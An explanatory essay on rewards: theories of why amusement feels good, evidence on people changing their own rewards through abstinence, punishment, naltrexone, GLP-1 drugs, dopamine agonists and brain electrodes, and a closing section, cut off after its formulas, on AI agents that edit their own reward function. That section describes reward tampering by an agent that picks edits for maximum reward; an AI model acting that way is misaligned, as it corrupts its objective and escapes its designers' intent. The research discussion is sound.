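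Psychologists have argued for decades about how generally rewards reduce people's interest in an activity. A 1999 review of 128 experiments by Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan found that expected material rewards tended to reduce later interest, while praise tended to increase it. Judy Cameron and David Pierce had concluded from an earlier review that the harm was limited to a narrow set of conditions. The experiments mostly used puzzles, games and drawing, so it's a guess that paying people to laugh would make jokes less funny.

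### Why not just tell oneself jokes?

If amusement is a reward and people can think of something funny at any time, it is surprising that they bother with comedians. In *Breakdown of Will* (2001), the psychiatrist George Ainslie argues that people can reward themselves with emotions more or less at will, but that the pleasure depends on an appetite that takes time to build up. Someone who can have the pleasure at any moment keeps taking it too early, until it is hardly worth having.

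The argument depends on how people discount delay. Instead of a constant discount factor, Ainslie uses a hyperbolic curve, which falls steeply at first and then flattens out:

value now = size of reward ÷ (1 + k × delay)

In this invented example, k is 3 and delay is in minutes. A private chuckle one minute after the last is worth 0.5, but a laugh that has built up for ten minutes is worth 10. One minute after the last chuckle, the bigger laugh is still nine minutes away, so its value now is 10 ÷ (1 + 3 × 9), or about 0.36. The person takes the 0.5. Doing this every minute adds up to 5 over ten minutes, half of what waiting would have brought. An hour beforehand, they would have preferred to wait, because the extra nine minutes would have made little difference then.

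Ainslie's solution is surprise. A comedian controls when the punchline comes, so the listener can't take the pleasure early. This would explain why daydreams fade and why a favourite joke gets weaker with repetition. Prediction errors offer a simpler explanation, since a joke that someone tells themselves contains no surprise, and it's hard to tell from the fading alone which explanation is right. Good evidence supports hyperbolic discounting of food and money, but the extension to amusement rests mostly on everyday experience. If Ainslie is right, amusement is an unusual reward, because a person can't get more of it simply by taking it on demand.

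### Does amusement pay for finding mistakes?

The best-known recent theory of what amusement is for began as Matthew Hurley's undergraduate thesis, according to Tufts Now's *Everyone’s a Comedian* (2012). Hurley developed it into the book *Inside Jokes* (2011) with the philosopher Daniel Dennett and the psychologist Reginald Adams. They argue that mirth, their word for the feeling of amusement, is a reward for discovering one's own mistaken assumptions. It works like this:

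1. People have to act before they have all the facts, so they fill in the gaps with guesses.
2. A wrong guess slips in unnoticed, and the person relies on it.
3. Something else the person knows or perceives conflicts with the guess, and they realise it was wrong.
4. If the mistake is harmless at the time, discovering it feels good.
5. Because it feels good, people put more effort into finding such mistakes.

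Bownds's *why we laugh* (2011) illustrates the theory with a joke about someone who wondered why a Frisbee was getting bigger, and then it hit them. The joke leads the listener to take the last words to mean a sudden realisation, and then to see that the Frisbee hit the person.

The reward is necessary because many mistakes don't become obvious on their own. The Washington Examiner's *Hee Hee=MC2*, a review of the book, gives the example of someone who plans to use Fred's office because Fred is away, and then finds Fred at his desk. Nobody needs a reward to notice that mistake. But finding an inconsistency whose consequences may be remote takes effort, and *In Memoriam Daniel Dennett* argues that evolution had to give the brain an incentive to do it. Mirth would then be a reward for an intermediate good, like the reward for sorting receipts.

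The theory explains why so many jokes depend on a misunderstanding. It explains old favourites less well, since a listener who knows the punchline has no mistake left to discover. Prenger and colleagues suggest that some jokes stay funny because people go on elaborating them. Another difficulty is that people often find mistakes, in a column of figures for instance, without being amused. Hurley and colleagues can reply that a mistake is funny only if it is harmless and was accepted without being noticed, but each condition they add makes the theory harder to test.

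Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, had earlier proposed something similar in *Humor and Censorship*. He argues that people need to learn which thoughts to avoid as well as which to pursue, and that humour mainly trains mental "censors" that block bad thoughts. A censor needs a record of what the person was thinking just before things went wrong, so building one briefly occupies short-term memory. This is why laughter interrupts whatever a person is doing.

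Minsky also uses this idea to improve on Freud's theory that jokes get forbidden thoughts past such censors, which explains rude jokes but not nonsense. On Minsky's view, circular reasoning needs blocking as much as a rude remark does, so both can be funny. Jokes often rely on bad analogies because analogies are among the most productive ways to think and also among the most likely to mislead.

### Or is laughter a sign of play?

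Byrnes thinks these theories mistake a side effect for the main purpose. Learning when not to use a method is part of practising any skill, and it usually isn't funny. A student who discovers that a favourite technique fails on a certain kind of maths problem learns to suppress a tempting thought, but probably doesn't laugh.

Byrnes favours the older theory that laughter is a play signal. Young animals play-fight because it prepares them for real fights, but a play-fight can turn into a real one by accident. A signal that means "this is only play" makes that less likely. Dogs bow to each other to signal play, and rats make high-pitched chirps when they play or when someone tickles them.

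Byrnes proposes that laughter occurs when the hypothalamus or brainstem receives some evidence that the stakes are high, such as a startle or a racing heart, and at the same time stronger evidence that they are low. If there is too little evidence of high stakes, nothing happens, and if there is too much, the evidence of low stakes disappears and the person is frightened or upset. Being tickled by a friend meets both conditions, but an attack by a stranger doesn't. People can't tickle themselves because their own touch doesn't startle them.

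A joke would meet the conditions by prompting two thoughts in quick succession, one that is alarming, confusing or embarrassing and another that makes it harmless. Thoughts can change several times a second, while Byrnes estimates that bodily arousal takes a second or two to fade, so the two signals overlap. In the Frisbee joke, the alarming thought would be of something flying at someone's face. *Play-mirth theory* (2024) has a related central idea, that every comic situation comes from a sudden shift from seeing something as serious to seeing it as less serious.

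The play theory explains tickling and chasing much better than the theory about mistakes does. It also fits Provine's observation that only about 10% to 20% of the remarks people laughed at in everyday conversation were even slightly humorous. Remarks like "I'll see you guys later!" and "Can I join you?" were more typical. But Byrnes concedes that the conditions are loose enough for a critic to suspect special pleading, since almost any joke contains some surprise or embarrassment. He also hasn't been able to identify the neurons involved. And he dropped a third condition, that the person must be in a social situation, partly because it seemed to imply that autistic people should never laugh.

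### Or does it hold groups together?

Monkeys and apes maintain their relationships by grooming, which releases endorphins, the body's natural opioids. Grooming takes time and works on one partner at a time. The anthropologist Robin Dunbar has proposed that laughter does the same job for several people at once, and Manninen and colleagues, including Dunbar, tested this idea with their opioid scans. *Laughter and its role in the evolution of human social bonding* describes a stronger test, in which researchers block the opioid receptors with a drug and see whether the bonding disappears.

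The behavioural evidence is mixed. Dunbar, Frangou and colleagues (2021), in *Laughter influences social bonding but not prosocial generosity to friends and strangers*, found that laughter raised pain thresholds and seemed to make people feel closer, but did not reliably make them more generous in a game where one person decides how much money to give another. A later paper, *Only empathy-related traits, not being mimicked or endorphin release, influence social closeness*, tested mimicry rather than laughter, but its finding counts against the link from endorphins to closeness on which Dunbar's proposal depends. *Opioidergic tuning of social attachment* supports that link, reporting that people felt less connected to others after taking an opioid-blocking drug.

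### What would separate the theories?

All four theories can explain why people enjoy a good joke with friends, so more examples of good jokes won't settle the matter. Varying one ingredient at a time, or studying what goes wrong when amusement is missing, would be more informative.

| What amusement is for | A test | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding mistaken assumptions (Hurley, Dennett and Adams) | Compare people who fell for the assumption with people who saw it coming | Both groups find the joke equally funny |
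| Training censors (Minsky) | Correct the same error with a joke or with a plain explanation | People repeat the error equally often |
| Signalling play (Byrnes) | Raise or lower arousal while telling the same joke | Arousal makes no difference to laughter |
| Bonding (Dunbar) | Block opioid receptors while friends laugh together | They feel just as close afterwards |

None of the experiments above did the first three of these. The theories are also compatible. Laughter could have started as a play signal and later become useful for bonding, while the pleasure of jokes came to reward some kinds of learning.

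The two accounts differ on what a person would lose by being amused less. If Hurley and colleagues are right, the 2013 commenter might have become worse at noticing mistakes, which could have undercut any gain in productivity. If Byrnes is right, the loss might be mainly social, because other people would get fewer signals that everything is fine. Nobody measured either effect in the commenter's case.

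Even if amusement generally serves a useful function, not every laugh does. Hurley and colleagues think comedians exploit a reward that evolved for something else, much as saccharin exploits the taste for sugar. Byrnes likewise expects the laughter mechanism to be active in many situations unrelated to practising for danger. Watching a fifth comedy in a week, for example, may do nothing for someone's reasoning, safety or friendships.

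### Useful for what?

Even if the fifth comedy is useless in all these ways, it could still be worth watching. If humour is good because it helps people make friends, one can ask what friends are good for, and if they are good because they help in a crisis, what surviving the crisis is good for. Aristotle argues at the start of the *Nicomachean Ethics* that if people choose everything for the sake of something else, the chain never ends and their desire is empty. Making the chain circular doesn't help, because someone who works in order to rest, and rests only in order to work, still has no reason to do either.

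A person has to value some things for themselves if anything is to be worth doing. This doesn't prove that humour is one of them, but humour is a more plausible candidate than productivity, which is valuable mostly for what it produces. Why humour evolved doesn't settle the question either. As Byrnes notes, a young squirrel plays simply because it enjoys playing.

The value claim also doesn't follow from the causal one. A smoker's brain treats nicotine as a reward, but many smokers don't think smoking is worth doing. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt's 1971 article *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* distinguishes first-order desires to do or have something, such as a cigarette, from second-order desires about one's own desires, such as wishing not to want cigarettes. Frankfurt describes two addicts with the same craving. One is glad to have it, while the other hates it and struggles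 against it, and only the second takes the drug against their own will.

On this view, someone who finds jokes rewarding but wants to enjoy them less isn't necessarily confused. The commenter had a second-order desire about amusement and tried to act on it. But a second-order desire can also be a mistake. Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a desire doesn't gain authority just by being about another desire. Someone might wish they laughed less only because a stern teacher once made them ashamed of laughing. The wish's authority depends on whether they would still have it after thinking about where it came from, which is closer to what considered aims are supposed to capture.

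In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagines a machine that could give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. He thinks most people would refuse to plug in for life, because they want to do things and be a certain kind of person, not just to have the experience of it. A machine that offered only amusement would produce the feeling of hearing a good joke or laughing with friends, without any joke or friends. Anyone who refuses it must value something about humour besides the feeling.

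People's reactions to the machine may partly reflect a preference for the life they already have. Felipe De Brigard (2010) asked students to imagine learning that their present life was a simulation. When he told them nothing about their real life, about half chose to stay. This weakens Nozick's evidence, but it doesn't show that only the feeling matters, because the rest chose reality without knowing what it was like.

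### Too much of a good thing

Even if humour is valuable for its own sake, a person can have too much of it. Joking takes time from other good things, and the tenth joke of the evening usually adds less than the first.

Suppose the bookkeeper, on reflection, values the week's first comedy at 9 purely for its own sake, the second at 6, the third at 3 and any others at 1 each. Each evening of tax forms is worth 4, because of what the refund will pay for. Seven evenings of comedy are worth 22 and seven evenings of forms are worth 28, but the best week, with two comedies and five evenings of forms, is worth 35. So watching comedy every night is too much and giving it up entirely is too little, even though the comedies are useful for nothing else.

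The argument holds even if laughter and tax refunds can't be measured on the same scale. It requires only that the bookkeeper, after some reflection, prefers spending an evening on tax forms to watching a fifth comedy, and most people make choices like that all the time.

A better objection is that amusement often takes little or no time. Someone can laugh at a colleague's remark and be back at work within seconds, or find a badly worded tax form funny while filling it in. The argument from oversupply is therefore much stronger against watching too many comedies than against finding too many things funny, which is what the commenter's rubber band was aimed at.

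## What happens when people try to change what they find rewarding?

Avoiding a reward is easier than finding it less rewarding. For example, it is easier to watch fewer comedies than to find fewer things funny. People have tried to change what they find rewarding by giving things up for a week, punishing themselves, taking drugs and having electrodes implanted in their brains. A method may change how often someone encounters a reward, its learned value V, the primary reward r, or the strength of the prediction error. Trials usually measure behaviour, so they can rarely show which of these changed.

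### Giving something up for a while

"Dopamine fasting" became popular in Silicon Valley in 2019. The psychologist Cameron Sepah, who did much to promote it, recommended limiting a particular impulsive habit, such as gaming or emotional eating, to set times. Some followers also gave up music, food and conversation. The name is misleading because the brain keeps releasing dopamine even when people avoid pleasurable activities, and Sepah said people shouldn't take it literally.

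No good controlled trial has tested dopamine fasting, but researchers have tested the effects of giving up a single activity. In 2020, Hunt Allcott and colleagues reported an experiment in which they paid people to deactivate Facebook for four weeks. This freed about an hour a day and made participants slightly happier. Several weeks after the payments ended, participants still used the Facebook app about 22% less than the comparison group.

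They used it less, but that doesn't mean they enjoyed it less when they did. Jordi Quoidbach and Elizabeth Dunn (2013) had people eat chocolate in two sessions a week apart. Those who gave it up in between savoured the second piece more than those who ate as usual or had a large supply. Someone who avoided comedy for a week might likewise find the next comedy they watched funnier. That would suit anyone who wanted more pleasure from fewer evenings of comedy, but not the commenter.

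Having less of something for months can change how much of it people like. In 1982, Mary Bertino and colleagues reported that after about five months on a low-salt diet, people preferred less salt in soup and on crackers than before. The diet had brought what they found rewarding closer to what was good for them. But when Paul Wise and colleagues (2016) put people on a low-sugar diet for three months, puddings came to taste sweeter to them, yet the amount of sugar they found most pleasant did not clearly change. Given this difference between salt and sugar, it's hard to predict how avoiding jokes for a few months would change a person's sense of humour.

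### Punishing a habit

Therapists were using rubber bands decades before the commenter did. In a 1971 case study, Michael Mahoney described a young man who snapped one against his wrist whenever he had an obsessive thought. He had the thoughts less often afterwards, but Mahoney also had him practise positive thoughts about himself. Other therapists reported success with similar methods, but mostly in one or two patients and without a comparison group. Therapists whose patients did not improve also had less reason to publish.

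Larger case series also mix treatments. *Indian contribution to behavior therapy* describes 29 patients with symptoms such as tremors and belching, to whom clinicians gave electric shocks that stopped when the patient behaved normally. Twenty-five recovered and were still well 9 to 14 months later. But the clinicians also rewarded normal behaviour socially and counselled the patients' families, so the results don't show how much the shocks contributed. The patients also didn't control the shocks, whereas someone who uses a rubber band controls when to snap it.

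Nail-biting is more like the commenter's other two habits. *Update on Diagnosis and Management of Onychophagia and Onychotillomania* lists bitter nail polish as a form of aversion therapy for it, along with habit reversal, in which people learn to notice the urge and do something else with their hands. Gilly Koritzky and Eldad Yechiam (2011) compared bitter polish with a non-removable wristband that served only as a reminder. Nails improved with both, and fewer people gave up on the wristband. A rubber band is also worn on the wrist, so some of its effect may come from noticing the habit rather than from the sting.

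Punishment can suppress a habit while the punishment lasts. In 1968, James Powell and Nathan Azrin gave heavy smokers a cigarette case that shocked them whenever they opened it. As the shocks got stronger, the smokers smoked fewer cigarettes, but they also carried the case for less of the day. When the shocks ended, they went back to smoking as much as before.

Suppose the bookkeeper gets a reward of 5 from laughing at a joke and −6 from a snap of the band. Laughing with the band on is worth −1, but laughing with the band in a drawer is still worth 5. A learner that can tell the two situations apart has no reason to stop enjoying jokes. It learns to leave the band in the drawer, much like the person with the shock collar in the 2013 discussion.

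Disulfiram, a drug that makes people ill if they drink, failed in this way in a 1986 trial with about 600 men. Richard Fuller and colleagues found that it did not lead to more continuous abstinence than a dummy dose or no drug. Only about a fifth of the men took their pills reliably. Other trials suggest that disulfiram works much better when somebody watches the person swallow it. The person then can't secretly skip the pill, although they can still refuse to turn up.

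The kind of punishment matters too. In the rat experiments described above, illness made a sweet taste disgusting, so punishment can change a primary reward. Dale Cannon and Timothy Baker (1981) found that a drug that induced vomiting gave a small group of men with alcoholism an aversion to alcohol, but electric shocks did not. Tastes seem to become associated with nausea far more readily than with pain, and nobody has found an equivalent for jokes. Even for alcohol, only a few treatment centres took up aversion therapy, according to *Cognitive-Behavioral Approaches to Alcoholism Treatment*.

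Punishment may also work least well on the habits people most want to break. In *Punishment resistance for cocaine is associated with inflexible habits in rats*, the rats that kept taking cocaine despite punishment also behaved the most habitually. Snapping a rubber band against the skin as self-punishment can cause injury, and it may become another form of self-harm for someone who already hurts themselves.

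### Rewarding effort

Someone could also try to make work more attractive, rather than trying to make a distraction less attractive as the commenter did. In a 1992 review, the psychologist Robert Eisenberger proposed that people and animals can develop "learned industriousness." If hard work regularly leads to reward, the feeling of effort becomes a sign that reward is coming, so it gains value and becomes less unpleasant. Because effort feels similar in many tasks, someone could then be more willing to work hard at something new.

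Georgia Clay and colleagues tested this in 2022. In a laboratory experiment with 121 people, they paid some participants according to their effort on a memory task, estimated from their heart activity, and paid the others amounts that didn't depend on effort. Everyone then chose the difficulty of a set of maths problems, knowing they would earn nothing for solving them. Those who had been paid for effort chose harder problems. Five online experiments with 1,457 people supported the result overall, and in 2024 Hause Lin and colleagues found a similar effect that extended to an unfamiliar task.

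In the experiment where children drew less after earning certificates for drawing, the children already enjoyed drawing and got the certificate simply for doing it. Clay and colleagues paid for effort at something most people find tiring, which may explain why the two results seem to contradict each other. For the bookkeeper, this suggests rewarding effort on the hardest part of a tax form instead of rewarding a finished form, and not paying for anything that is already fun.

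The main doubt is how long the change lasts. People chose their maths problems soon after the training, so these experiments don't show that an afternoon of it has a lasting effect. On the standard account, effort that no longer leads to reward should lose its learned value, as the tone does when juice stops following it.

Self-reward is also hard to enforce. Someone who promises themselves a chocolate after each form can eat the chocolate without filling in the form, just as they can take off the rubber band.

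### Practising with a brain scanner

Jeff MacInnes and colleagues (2016) tested whether people could learn to raise activity in the dopamine system with thoughts alone. People in a brain scanner tried to motivate themselves with any thoughts or images they liked, while a display showed the activity of their ventral tegmental area, a small midbrain region that contains many dopamine neurons. They couldn't raise this activity reliably at first, but after one training session they could do it without the display. Other groups, who saw false feedback, feedback from a different region or no feedback, could not.

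Two other experiments were less encouraging. James Sulzer and colleagues reported in 2013 that people could raise midbrain activity while they saw feedback, but not after it was removed. Matthias Kirschner and colleagues (2018) asked 22 cocaine users and 28 other people to imagine rewards unrelated to drugs. Feedback strengthened the effect of this imagery on midbrain activity, but the improvement did not last in a later test without feedback. The cocaine users with the most obsessive thoughts about the drug were the worst at raising this activity.

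The scans gave only indirect evidence of dopamine, and from a tiny brain region. The experiments also did not establish that participants wanted different things in daily life afterward. If someone did learn to produce dopamine bursts at will, they would need to produce them only after useful actions. Otherwise, they would strengthen whatever they happened to be doing.

### Blocking the pleasure of a drink

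Drugs offer firmer evidence because researchers can give half the participants a placebo. Alcohol makes the brain release some of its own opioids, and naltrexone blocks the receptors those opioids act on, so a drink becomes less rewarding. Taking naltrexone is one of the clearest examples of a person editing their own reward function. If someone drinks while the drug is active, each drink is worse than expected, so the learned value of drinking should fall. John David Sinclair, a researcher in Finland, therefore argued that people should take naltrexone before drinking and not only while abstaining.

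In an early trial, Joseph Volpicelli and colleagues (1992) gave naltrexone or a placebo to 70 men being treated for alcoholism. Over twelve weeks, 23% of the men on naltrexone relapsed, compared with 54% of those on placebo. Later trials found smaller effects. A 2023 review by Melissa McPheeters and colleagues estimated that about eleven people have to take the tablets for one of them to avoid returning to heavy drinking. The injected form also has a modest effect. *Once-weekly semaglutide versus placebo in patients with alcohol use disorder* (Klausen, Justesen and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis in which people given the injections had about 1.2 fewer heavy drinking days a month than those given a placebo.

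Naltrexone can cause nausea and dizziness, and it stops opioid painkillers from working properly. It might also be expected to dull pleasures other than drinking, since the brain's opioids are involved in those too. In a small experiment, Adiel Mallik and colleagues (2017) played people their favourite music after a dose of naltrexone or a placebo. Their smiling and frowning muscles reacted less after naltrexone, so the drug seemed to dampen responses to both happy and sad music.

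Patients who take naltrexone for longer seem to keep most of their pleasures. Charles O'Brien and colleagues (2011) asked 74 people receiving long-term injections of it how much they enjoyed various activities. The patients rated drinking much lower than sex, exercise and other everyday pleasures. But the study had no ratings from before the treatment and no comparison group, so it could not have detected a slight dulling of every pleasure. Naltrexone seems to affect the enjoyment of alcohol much more than most other pleasures, but it probably affects some of those too.

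### Weight-loss drugs and alcohol

Semaglutide, sold as Ozempic and Wegovy, imitates GLP-1, a hormone that the gut releases after a meal. Doctors prescribe it for diabetes and obesity, but patients began to report losing interest in alcohol too. In a survey described in Harvard Gazette's *About half of drinkers on GLP-1s say they imbibed less* (2026), 44.2% of people who drank while taking a GLP-1 drug said they had cut down, and only three people said they drank more. The survey had no comparison group, and some people who start a weight-loss drug are presumably trying to give up other things too.

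The largest published semaglutide trial in people seeking treatment avoids that problem. Klausen and colleagues gave 108 people with alcohol use disorder and obesity weekly injections of semaglutide or a saltwater placebo for 26 weeks, and offered everyone talking therapy. At the start, participants drank heavily on about 17 days out of 30. The share of heavy drinking days fell by 41.1 percentage points with semaglutide and 26.4 with placebo. After adjusting for each person's starting level, the difference was 13.7 points, or about four days a month. That is more than three times the figure for injected naltrexone, though the two figures come from different trials with different patients.

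Klausen and colleagues tried to hide which injection participants were getting by having a nurse give it while they wore a blindfold and listened to music through headphones. Many participants probably guessed anyway, because 57% of the semaglutide group reported nausea, against 7% of the placebo group. Five people in the placebo group left because they had got a semaglutide prescription elsewhere. But a blood marker of drinking fell in the semaglutide group and stayed level in the placebo group, so it is unlikely that participants simply told the researchers what they hoped to hear.

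In a smaller trial, Hendershot, Bremmer and colleagues (2025), in *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder*, gave low doses to half of 48 people who were not trying to cut down. Over nine weeks, those on semaglutide had fewer drinks on the days they drank, but they drank just as often. A 2026 trial of semaglutide tablets in 50 people had a similar outcome. CU Anschutz's press release, *Can Oral Semaglutide Reduce Alcohol Use?* (2026), emphasises fewer heavy drinking days and lower daily cravings. Hedrih (2026), in *Semaglutide might reduce how much people with alcohol use disorder drink*, reports that the trial missed its main target and that participants did not drink less often.

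This pattern looks more like feeling full than like losing interest. Someone who no longer found alcohol rewarding should eventually stop choosing to drink, but these people drank as often as before and stopped sooner. In the trial by Klausen and colleagues, the people who lost more weight on semaglutide also tended to cut down more on heavy drinking, which fits with feeling full because alcohol is high in calories. But craving also fell in both trials of the injections. An experiment in mice, reported in Technology Networks' *GLP-1 Weight Loss Drugs May Reduce Eating for Pleasure*, found that newer GLP-1 drugs can suppress eating for pleasure through a reward circuit deep in the brain. The drugs may well both make people feel full and reduce their interest in alcohol.

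Not every drug of this type has worked for everyone. In an earlier trial of 127 patients, only 58 of whom completed it, exenatide did not reduce heavy drinking days overall, according to *Searching for New Pharmacological Treatments of Alcohol Use Disorder (AUD)*. Pemvidutide, which imitates GLP-1 and a second hormone, did better in a trial of about 100 people. Patients taking it ended the trial with 4.2 fewer heavy drinking days a week than at the start, compared with 2.75 fewer for those on placebo, according to BioSpace's *Altimmune gears up for FDA meeting on pivotal Phase 3 trial*. Two trials of another drug, with 1,100 people each, should finish in early 2028 and give a much better idea of the size of the effect.

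### Do other pleasures go flat?

A drug that reduces appetite for both food and alcohol might reduce appetite for everything. Some users describe themselves as flat or joyless, according to *'We have no freaking clue' what weight-loss drugs are doing* (Bennett, 2026). Daniel Drucker, a pioneer of research on these drugs who also advises companies that make them, told the Daily Herald that the effect could become extreme in some people at some doses and blunt other rewards.

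Semaglutide's effect on the use of other drugs is inconsistent. It seemed to reduce smoking among 13 smokers in Hendershot and colleagues' trial, but not among 31 in Klausen and colleagues' trial. The people who took tablets used cannabis on fewer days. Most patients would be glad of that, but it suggests that the drug affects more than what the patient set out to change.

Trials have found no general loss of pleasure. Depression scores didn't differ between the groups in the trial by Hendershot and colleagues, and people on semaglutide in the larger trial reported slightly better psychological health than those on placebo. In the main obesity trials, 2.8% of people on semaglutide had depressive symptoms that needed a clinical evaluation, compared with 4.1% on placebo, according to *Oral semaglutide-associated depression in a patient with type 2 diabetes mellitus*. But those trials excluded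 people with recent major depression, so they provide little evidence about the patients of most concern.

The same case report describes a patient who became depressed on semaglutide and again after restarting it, which is stronger evidence of a link than a single episode. It also cites an analysis of side-effect reports to the US drug regulator, in which depression was reported disproportionately often with semaglutide. Such reports can't establish a rate, because people are more likely to report a side effect they have read about.

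Two studies looked directly at motivation. Gill and colleagues (2026), in *Semaglutide and Effort-Based Decision-Making in Major Depressive Disorder*, gave semaglutide tablets or a placebo to 72 people with depression for 16 weeks. Participants then chose between an easy task for a small reward and a harder one for a larger reward that they might not get. Those on semaglutide became more willing to work for the larger rewards, apparently because effort put them off less. But this was a secondary analysis of a trial with another purpose, and McDonald, in *It can help weight loss and ward off disease*, quotes an expert who cautions that the result doesn't mean semaglutide is an antidepressant.

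*Computational phenotyping of effort-based decision-making in type-2 diabetes on and off semaglutide* (Mehrhof, Fleming and Nord, 2026) compared 58 people with diabetes who took semaglutide with 54 who did not. The groups had similar scores for apathy and loss of pleasure, and were about equally willing to work for points. Twenty-five of those on semaglutide took the tests twice, one day and six days after an injection, and the timing made no difference. The researchers did not assign the drug at random, and those who took it were sicker, so the study could have missed a real effect in either direction.

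An average can also hide a minority whose lives become duller, because other patients feel better after losing weight. The trials show that this is unlikely for a prospective patient, but not that it's impossible. None of these researchers measured amusement, so the evidence doesn't cover jokes.

### When dopamine drugs create new rewards

Parkinson's disease kills dopamine neurons. Dopamine agonists, such as pramipexole and ropinirole, strengthen part of the dopamine signal by acting on some of dopamine's receptors, which helps patients move. While taking these drugs, some patients who had never cared for gambling began to gamble away their savings. Others shopped, ate or sought sex compulsively.

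In a survey of 3,090 patients that Daniel Weintraub and colleagues reported in 2010, 17.1% of those taking an agonist had at least one of these four problems, compared with 6.9% of those who weren't. Of all the patients, 5.0% had a gambling problem and 5.7% bought compulsively. Weintraub and colleagues later found that people with untreated Parkinson's disease had such symptoms about as often as healthy people (18.5% against 20.3%), which suggests that the disease itself isn't responsible. These rates are higher than in the survey because they include milder symptoms. Doctors have also seen these problems in people who take the same drugs for restless legs.

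The risk grows over time. Jean-Christophe Corvol and colleagues (2018) followed about 400 patients and estimated that about 52% of those who had ever taken an agonist developed a problem within five years, compared with 12% of those who never had. Doctors didn't assign the drugs at random in either study, so part of the difference could be due to which patients were given them.

One explanation is that the drugs weaken the brain's response to losses. Dopamine neurons pause after a disappointment, but an agonist keeps stimulating the receptors during the pause. Michael Frank and colleagues (2004) found a similar pattern in patients with Parkinson's disease, who learned better from good outcomes on their dopamine medication and better from bad outcomes off it.

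Suppose the bookkeeper can buy a lottery ticket that costs 6 and pays 10 half the time. The learned value of the prize normally settles around 5, so the bookkeeper doesn't buy. If a drug halves the negative errors, the value rises until the increases from wins balance the smaller decreases from losses, at about 6.67. That is more than the ticket's price, so the bookkeeper buys it and loses 1 on average each time. Tax refunds that always arrive would keep their usual value, because they never fall short of what the bookkeeper expects. Changing the strength of the signal can therefore alter the value of some rewards much more than others, without anyone choosing which.

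Most patients improve when they reduce or stop the drug, but some find stopping very hard. Christina Rabinak and Melissa Nirenberg (2010) found that 5 of 26 patients who tapered off an agonist had withdrawal symptoms such as panic, low mood and craving for the drug. All five also had a history of problems such as compulsive gambling.

### Pressing the button

In James Olds and Peter Milner's 1954 experiment, one rat stimulated its own brain more than 7,500 times in 12 hours by pressing a lever, but it almost stopped pressing when the experimenters switched off the current. Olds reported in 1958 that the rats' behavior depended heavily on where the electrode was placed. Some rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus pressed about 2,000 times an hour for a day or so, until they were exhausted, while rats with electrodes in parts of the forebrain slowed down as if they had had enough.

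Whether such rats starve also depends on where the electrode is placed and when they can eat. Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy (1965) let hungry rats choose between food and stimulation for one hour a day, their only chance to eat. Rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus spent so much of the hour on stimulation that some would have died. Rats with electrodes in the septal area, where Olds and Milner had got strong results, kept eating.

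In New Orleans, the psychiatrist Robert Heath gave human patients similar buttons. In a 1963 report, he described a man who could stimulate several parts of his own brain. The button the man pressed most often gave him the frustrating sense of being about to remember something, and he kept pressing it to try to bring the memory back. Another button felt better. He wanted the stimulation more than he liked it, like the rats that ate avidly without seeming to enjoy the food.

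In 1972, Heath and Charles Moan described trying to make a gay man attracted to women through brain stimulation. In one three-hour session, he pressed the button that delivered the stimulation about 1,500 times, and he protested when they took it away. The experiment had only one patient and no control, and he and the experimenters had every reason to please each other, so it provides no useful evidence that they changed his attractions. It is better evidence of what can go wrong when someone else decides which of a person's rewards need correcting.

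A later case is closer to wireheading by choice. In 1986, Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a woman whose doctors had implanted an electrode in her thalamus to relieve chronic pain. The stimulation also produced erotic feelings. At her worst, she stimulated herself all day, neglected her family and her hygiene, and developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. She tampered with the device to get a stronger current. Several times she asked her family to keep it from her, then demanded it back.

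Surgeons now implant electrodes to treat Parkinson's disease and, less often, severe psychiatric illness, and doctors limit the current. Matthis Synofzik and colleagues (2012) described a 33-year-old man with obsessive-compulsive disorder who had electrodes in the nucleus accumbens. As his doctors raised the voltage, he became happy, and then so euphoric that he felt overwhelmed. He preferred a lower setting, but asked them to leave it slightly above what his treatment required so that he would feel a bit happier for the next few weeks, and they refused.

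Such a burst of euphoria when the voltage goes up is evidently different from finding ordinary life rewarding again. In a trial by Darin Dougherty and colleagues (2015), 30 people with severe depression had electrodes placed in nearby regions. After 16 weeks, 3 of 15 patients had responded with the current on, and 2 of 14 with it off. The trial was small, but an effect as strong as the one on the rats would probably have shown up.

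### How selective and lasting are the changes?

| Method | Main change | Other pleasures | After it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving something up | Exposure, and sometimes taste | Little sign of harm | Facebook use stayed lower for weeks |
| Self-punishment | Learned value while the punisher is there | Unknown | Smoking returned |
| Rewarding effort | Learned value of effort | Spreads to other tasks, as intended | Known only for the short term |
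| Neurofeedback | Midbrain activity | Unknown | Usually no carry-over |
| Naltrexone | Primary reward | Slight dulling in one experiment | Benefit weakens |
| GLP-1 drugs | Appetite, and probably reward | No change on average, some reports of flatness | Weight returns, drinking uncertain |
| Dopamine agonists | Strength of the signal | Some become compulsive | Usually fades, sometimes with withdrawal |
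| Electrodes | The reward circuit itself | Can crowd out everything else | Usually stops with the current |

The drugs that most reliably change what people find rewarding don't seem to change it permanently. In a large American trial of alcohol treatments, published in 2006, naltrexone's advantage was no longer statistically significant a year after treatment ended. In an obesity trial, people who stopped taking semaglutide regained, within a year, about two thirds of the weight they had lost. The effect may fade even during treatment. *Precision obesity medicine* reports that cravings for sweet food had returned by week 104 in people still taking semaglutide.

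Being able to stop the treatment is partly an advantage for someone who might regret the change. A person who takes naltrexone and misses the pleasure of wine can stop taking the drug. But they can also stop on the evening when they most want a drink. This is why disulfiram works better when someone watches the person take it, and why the woman with the thalamic electrode asked her family to take the device away.

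## Would an agent that could edit its own reward improve it or corrupt it?

Drugs and electrodes change a person's rewards imprecisely, and the change usually wears off when the treatment stops. A program might be able to rewrite its reward function exactly and permanently. Whether it would improve or ruin the function depends on how it judges possible edits. If it picks whichever edit will bring the most reward, it will ruin the function.

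### Three ways to judge an edit

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, imagine an agent that can make any change to itself at any time. At every step it chooses an ordinary action and also chooses the reward function it will have next. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. (They call this a utility function, because it can score the agent's whole history and not just a signal from outside.) They compare three kinds of agent, which value a plan in different ways:

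hedonistic value = E_keep[R₁(h₁) + γR₂(h₂) + γ²R₃(h₃) + …]

ignorant value = E_keep[R₀(h₁) + γR₀(h₂) + γ²R₀(h₃) + …]

realistic value = E_real[R₀(h₁) + γR₀(h₂) + γ²R₀(h₃) + …]

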